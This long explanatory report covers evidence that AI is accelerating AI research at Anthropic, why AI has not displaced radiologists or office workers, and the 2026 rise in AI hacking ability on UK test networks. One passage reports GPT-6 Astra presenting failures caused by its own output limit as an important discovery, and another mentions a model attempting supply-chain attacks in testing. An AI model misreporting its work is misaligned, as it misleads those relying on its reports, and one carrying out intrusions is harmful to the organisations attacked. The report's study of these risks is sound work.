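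Ord has proposed that the scores may partly reflect a one-off gain, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models and larger runs usually bring such gains. If the trend line allows for one such jump, the rest of it is only about 1.4 times as steep as before, 80,000 Hours reports. The later models are some evidence against this reading, because they should have fallen back towards the old slope if Mythos was a single step. But there are only three of them, all trained within about four months, and the slope of a line through so few points can vary a lot by chance.

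The estimates differ as follows:

| Basis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| METR's results under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's result with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Ord's reading, with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

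METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration reflects catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked what he could with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him.

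All these figures are above 1, so the dispute is about how large the acceleration is. Two years' worth of progress takes about 17 months at 1.4 times the old pace and under 13 months at 1.9 times.

### What caused the speed-up

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about this estimate. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

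A rival explanation is that Anthropic has much more money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and that this revenue pays for more computing. Money also pays for staff and training data. An outsider who saw only the scores might reasonably attribute them to Anthropic's budget.

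METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That rules out the most obvious way spending could explain it, but not the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments, better data or a larger staff. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted.

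A similar speed-up across the industry around April 2024 gives some reason for caution. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which humans invented, so a near-doubling can come from one good idea. It can also be hard to tell which idea was responsible, since Epoch AI notes that several related changes happened within the same few months.

The timing supports AI as a cause this time, because the acceleration began in about October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's own measurements also show AI's role growing while progress stayed fast. Under its R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a brief instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in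 February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude hadn't reached full autonomy in any area.

The index measures who does the work. Claude could be doing more of it without making it much faster, for instance if people spend the time they save checking its output. The results fit METR's conclusion, but they would also fit a much smaller effect. Anthropic also designed the index and applied it to itself.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

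Doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (She didn't take part in METR's investigation or see the unredacted report.)

Effective compute grows when training compute increases or algorithms improve, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

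Algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, and gives the two equal importance. Progress on algorithms then rises with the square root of labour:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power, research labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

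Running the calculation forwards gives a useful check on claims about productivity. In the earlier rough division of credit, compute contributed 47% of progress and algorithms 53%. With those shares:

overall speed-up = 0.47 + 0.53 × √(labour speed-up)

| Source of the labour figure | Labour speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from lines of code | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
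| An earlier figure from Anthropic | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Cotra's estimate | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | 12 times | 2.3 times |

This version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so it overstates overall progress in every row. Even so, labour has to speed up more than eightfold before overall progress doubles.

The figure in the first row comes from METR (2026), a July note examining Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the same formula applies, eight times the code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that eight times the code almost certainly overstates the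 gain in productivity.

The fourfold productivity figure met with disbelief when Anthropic first suggested it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, explains that for the figure to be true, Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI as much as giving every technical employee four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, for each hour that passed. The post calls that very unlikely, but according to its title, its forecast would change radically if the figure turned out to be true.

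By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Cotra finds the close match with her own estimate striking, but it adds little support because the staff figures come from quick Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. In May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging such effects.

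The calculation therefore fits poorly with METR's conclusion. The volume of code, which is the evidence outsiders can inspect best, supports an overall speed-up of about 1.4. For the speed-up to reach 2, AI must be helping a great deal with work that the volume of code doesn't reflect, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, or the formula must be wrong about how much labour matters.

### Models still struggle to invent methods

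The results look much less impressive when AI works on its own. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

METR had found something similar in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, which at that rate would pay for a gain of about 4% by people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The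 contest's organiser considered about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

These results conflict with METR's findings at Anthropic less directly than they seem to, because the tests measure what a model can invent alone, while Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mostly from AI assistance. One researcher described finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. A model that produces mediocre ideas can still write and run experiments for someone with better ones. Anthropic's internal models are also stronger than the ones in these tests.

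They do count against the more dramatic forecasts. If people still supply the important ideas, a company can speed up only until its researchers run out of ideas worth testing or time to read the results. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, stressed the same limit in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, although development could accelerate further by default.

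### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic had already set a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than more compute or other inputs.

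In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure over 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from numbers in the private report.

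METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

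In early November, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it already had. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic confirmed this in a later filing, citing the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. It had planned to have much stronger security against model theft, and monitoring of all its AI development, in place by the time it met the threshold.

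The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in the measurement. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so nobody can say which month the true figure passed 2. A company that waits for its best estimate to reach 2 has about an even chance of acting late. Setting a lower trigger, or acting once the upper end of the range crosses 2, would make a late response less likely but would cause more false alarms.

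### What outsiders can conclude

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and, where it could, to name the subjects of the missing evidence. The missing parts include most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of what might slow progress down.

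McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that a full account of what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would increase the danger by helping other companies go faster. The safety argument is plausible, but a company with rivals would want to withhold these details anyway. Outsiders can't tell how many of the deletions safety concerns would justify.

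According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe in one after seeing evidence that readers can't see. Their conclusion is more persuasive than it would be if they had expected an acceleration from the start. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. METR's team also saw only one company, through data that the company supplied.

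An outsider therefore has good grounds to believe that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of this speedup, given the timing and AI's growing share of the work. The 80% figure rests on METR's judgement, and nobody else can reproduce it. An official who needs a number should use a range and check whether the plan would work at both ends.

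Whether progress keeps accelerating matters more than its current speed. If two years' worth of progress takes 12 months now, then 6, then 3, and so on, the whole series adds up to less than two years. If diminishing returns hold the pace where it is, the next two years bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is a great deal but still leaves time to react. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and thinks METR's report makes superintelligence within one to two years much more likely.

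Public evidence is thinnest on what might limit progress. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit it over the next 12 months, but METR changed its view of those limits several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its final view.

If Anthropic releases its newest models, outside groups will be able to score them and check how fast progress was. The scores won't show whether people or AI found the methods behind that progress, because a model performs the same either way.

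## Radiology and office work: when ability grows faster than its effects

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but the best-known forecast about a particular job was wrong in the opposite direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training new radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than humans within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more radiologists ten years later.

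Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The staff who operate the scanners are scarce too. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size normally would.

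### What the scan-reading systems can do

Hospitals have acquired AI software for radiology. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes radiologists using AI to decide which scans to look at first, to sharpen images and to help summarise reports. One company says its software saves a radiologist nearly an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports.

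AI's skill at reading scans is uneven. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón rates AI about as good as an ordinary radiologist or an emergency doctor at reading emergency X-rays of chests, bones and joints, but worse than a radiologist who specialises in them. It also raises false alarms, such as flagging a nipple as a possible tumour, and Palazón thinks it currently creates more work than it saves. The Australian magazine Inside Story reports that models do worse in real hospitals, where scans can differ a lot from their training data. Hinton was therefore too early about AI's ability as well as jobs.

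Radiologists would still be useful alongside a system that beat them on average. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules in chest scans, while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.5% (5% × 10%). Some nodules are hard for both, so the real gain would be smaller, but Langlotz also told Smithsonian Magazine that AI makes mistakes a human wouldn't. However, a doctor has to check many correct answers to find the rare wrong one.

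### Hinton's two explanations

Hinton discussed his mistake in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. His first explanation was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper. The radiologist's time is a large part of the cost of a scan, so when AI reduces that time, hospitals do more scans.

His second was that he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who had become a radiologist, disliked people and spent all day interpreting scans. Most radiologists do much more than that. Inside Story cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

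A little arithmetic shows how the two explanations combine. Let r be the fraction of reading time that remains once AI helps, and suppose all the other work grows in step with the number of scans:

total work = number of scans × (0.64 + 0.36 × r)

With the starting level set at 100, radiologists' total work becomes:

| Effect of AI on reading time | Same number of scans | 25% more scans | 56% more scans |
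|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 125 | 156 |
| Halves it | 82 | 103 | 128 |
| Removes it | 64 | 80 | 100 |

Caseloads in the United States rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. With that much growth, AI could halve the time radiologists spend reading scans and hospitals would still need slightly more radiologists. Hinton's point about AI making scans cheaper explains only part of the growth, because Americans have also grown older and more of them have health insurance.

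Payment rules put the bottom row out of reach for now. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The economist Joshua Gans notes that private insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he was "way early". He also thinks other jobs have less protection. He expects AI to replace call centre staff, because people won't phone much more about their bills when answering them becomes cheaper. The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple questions report longer human calls, because employees now have time for harder problems. It is difficult to know how much a lower price will increase demand for a service until the price has fallen.

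### A trial with experienced programmers

Programmers can use AI without a licence or an insurer's consent, so programming is a good place to look for AI's effects without those obstacles. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on others. The developers recorded how long each task took.

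Developers studied by METR took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but they thought it was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask employees how much time AI saves them.

A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

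| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, mostly because of what developers said in interviews and because the trial likely understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

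Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured total falls from 70 hours to 65, a saving of 7%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more might refuse.

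METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but the intervals alone don't support a claim that strong. Later evidence, such as the estimate based on the volume of code at Anthropic, is less direct, and some METR researchers dispute that estimate.

Finishing sooner also doesn't mean the work is good enough. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real software tasks and passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. METR's reviewers read a sample of its code and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

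### Epoch AI grades its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on a wider range of office work. It gave them 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch then checked the result against the requirements it would apply to an employee.

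The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

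An unfinished AI draft can still save time, depending on where its faults are. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours to write. If checking the AI's version takes one hour and fixing it takes two, the draft saves an hour. If the faults are in the hardest parts and fixing them takes three and a half hours, the total is four and a half hours, longer than the employee would have taken alone. This is one way experienced programmers could lose time using a tool that often gives them useful code.

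In November, Hong (2026) graded two newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although an employer would have expected work of about the same quality from their roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

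None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. This result understates what the models can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, models will keep failing it even as AI takes over more of the work.

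Even a perfect score on tasks like these would leave out much of a job. Epoch AI gives an example from GDPval, another benchmark of office work, in which an account manager who already has a spreadsheet of prices prepares a quote for a client. Somebody still has to find the client and keep the business. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

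### The case for AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known general argument for expecting AI's effects to be slow. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, making useful products, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into everyday use. Invention can be quick, but diffusion is slower because firms have to reorganise, people have to learn new habits and governments have to change laws. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes can kill people.

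Radiology fits this argument well, and so do the figures on use at work. Todd estimates that AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The commentator Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid gains in ability were right, but this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him, and he asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

AI companies' sales have grown faster than most forecasters expected, which is the most obvious evidence that AI's effects are keeping pace with its abilities. But those sales are a cost to the customers, so they show that customers expect a benefit without showing that their profits have risen.

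A second reply is that evidence of weak performance goes out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the gain may come from better scaffolding, and Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. Even so, the first figure was badly out of date within a year. The same goes for METR's 19% slowdown, which was measured with tools from early 2025.

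Slow adoption across the economy also doesn't protect against some harms, because they don't depend on widespread use. A criminal group needs only one capable model and a few people who can use it. AI could likewise speed up research inside a single AI company while most other firms are still deciding whether to buy it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what is holding AI back. Hong and colleagues argue that employers hand over a task once the output is reliably good enough, so effects that have been small for years could arrive quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies a delay even after the output is good enough. Programming supports Hong and colleagues, because within about a year some developers went from being slower with AI to refusing to work without it. METR reports that by February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code was writing about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub,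 the main site for sharing code. Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but less firmly than it first appears, because the scan-reading systems still fall short of specialists. AI probably spreads quickly where one person can decide to use a tool and easily undo its mistakes, and much more slowly where an institution has to take responsibility for them.

### What a ministry can learn from a higher score

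When a new model scores much higher at reading chest X-rays, that task may soon cost less. To estimate how many radiologists it will need, a health ministry also has to know how much of their time the task takes, how long they will spend checking the AI's readings, and how many more scans doctors will order. It can collect most of this information before the model arrives. It can also test the model on scans from its own hospitals and count false alarms and follow-up tests as well as tumours found.

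Training decisions deserve particular caution because they take years to reverse. A US radiology residency often lasts five or six years. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the country would now lack several years of new radiologists during a shortage. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists could still cause such a gap by discouraging students from entering the field.

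Total employment may be the wrong measure for a labour ministry to watch. Jones suggests that AI can remove the routine work on which beginners used to learn without eliminating the occupation. This is an opinion with no data behind it yet, but a ministry could check it cheaply by tracking the hiring of new entrants separately from total employment. The change might also appear in job advertisements and starting pay, perhaps a year or two before total employment moves, but it can't be seen in test scores.

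Governments also partly determine how quickly AI affects jobs. If Medicare began to pay for scans that no doctor had read, hospitals would have a strong reason to stop paying doctors to read them, and demand for radiologists could fall even if AI got no better.

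## The rise in AI hacking ability during 2026

The obstacles that have slowed AI in radiology hardly apply to criminals who use it for hacking. In April 2026 a model took over a small, weakly defended test network from start to finish for the first time. By December two newer models had taken over a much better protected one in every run they completed. Attacks on real organisations also rose that autumn, and governments had only months to respond.

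### What a simulated network tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts 2023 models at the level of an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience.

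Each of these challenges tests one skill. A real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many computers and take experts days or weeks. AISI therefore builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The model starts with some access to the network and a goal, such as taking control of it, and has to work out what to do next. This tests the model's knowledge and its ability to carry out a long plan and recover from mistakes.

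The first of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would mean the success rate per step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%. Ten attempts are few enough that luck could explain the difference, but the newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

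### The hardened network

AISI expected undefended networks to become too easy, so it spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections that include a dedicated computer for administrators and software that guards each machine automatically. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy was built without a deliberate route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

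| Model | Network | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in September | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
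| GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

Going from 0% to 100% makes the improvement look more abrupt than it probably was. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests, including one that uses real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of the work, and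 GPT-6 Astra still failed at much of it.

### What the result leaves open

The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public versions, so the test measured what the models can do. A customer who asked a public version for the same help might not get it.

Zero Energy also had no security team, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. A median run of 15 hours would give real defenders some time to notice an intruder. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

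The third limit is that a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI had meant them to get past the company's outward-facing computers first, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. The mistake probably doesn't explain the improvement between models, because The Last Ones gives models a position inside the network by design, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, presumably with the same mistake in place.

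Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reports that the NCSC still considers it probably better protected than many real networks. AISI adds that a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide could have improved the models' results. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he doesn't take the test as proof that they could reliably break into any well-protected one.

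### Attacks on real organisations

On 24 November, a week before AISI published these results, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent found a way in after 90 minutes.

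The NCSC judged that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, so its size is hard to judge. The security firm Infrawatch has found 8,105 computers running attack software of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the figure doesn't measure the number of attacks. The NCSC's annual figures (1,831 reports, of which 80 concerned nationally significant incidents) stop at the end of August, just before the rise began.

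AI-assisted attacks can do serious damage even with old methods. In late November, one disabled several online systems at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of people lost access to benefits services for days. By 1 December the government had not named the attacker.

In the autumn attacks the NCSC reported, attackers exploited neglected weaknesses, often using models well behind the best. Zero Energy had few such weaknesses, but the Astra models still got through in AISI's tests. The NCSC's reassurance about good practice therefore applies to the attacks it has seen so far, but may not hold once attackers have models as strong as Astra.

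Haigh expects downloadable models of that strength during 2027, because they trail the best models by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release gives a date between January and March, which may be too early. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones, and AISI cautions that it can't tell from its measurements whether downloadable models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Cost won't be much of an obstacle. A long attempt at a test network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download.

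### What companies did

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but held it back from general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). At the same time, it launched Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's hacking ability, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks (Epoch AI, 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*).

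By early May, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5's scores show how little time one company can gain by holding back a model, though they don't show that Mythos Preview was harmless. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, the model it had held back.

AISI sees much of models' hacking ability as a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company can't prevent it just by not training models to hack.

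A developer could instead remove cyberattack material from the training data. In October, AISI found that this kind of filtering worked for downloadable biology models but that further training might undo its effect. The same could happen with hacking.

OpenAI relied on restricting what users could get from its models. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, sets a "Critical" level for hacking that a model can reach in either of two ways:

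- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It devises and carries out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes it as the first model OpenAI released with a Critical rating. OpenAI requires extra vetting for fuller access to GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities, and says it tightened that model's safeguards after AISI tested an early version.

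AISI considers its results evidence for the Critical rating of both Astra models. The results fit the second definition best, but not perfectly, because the setup mistake let the models skip the first stage of an attack. Evidence for the first definition has to come from real systems. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra, working by itself, found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems.

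### What governments did

After the Mythos Preview announcement, UK ministers told business leaders in an open letter that the defences against AI-driven attacks were the same basic measures the government already recommended. They also pointed to a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, and promised a national action plan. The communications regulator Ofcom told operators of essential services to assess the risk from advanced AI under their existing legal duties. In July the NCSC proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend systems in real time. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supported the idea in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, but warned that a wrong automatic response in a hospital or factory could be as disruptive as an attack.

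The advice became more urgent in December. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days. AISI had shown its findings to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, before he called for global action on 30 November. King Charles was due to host an AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace that Friday.

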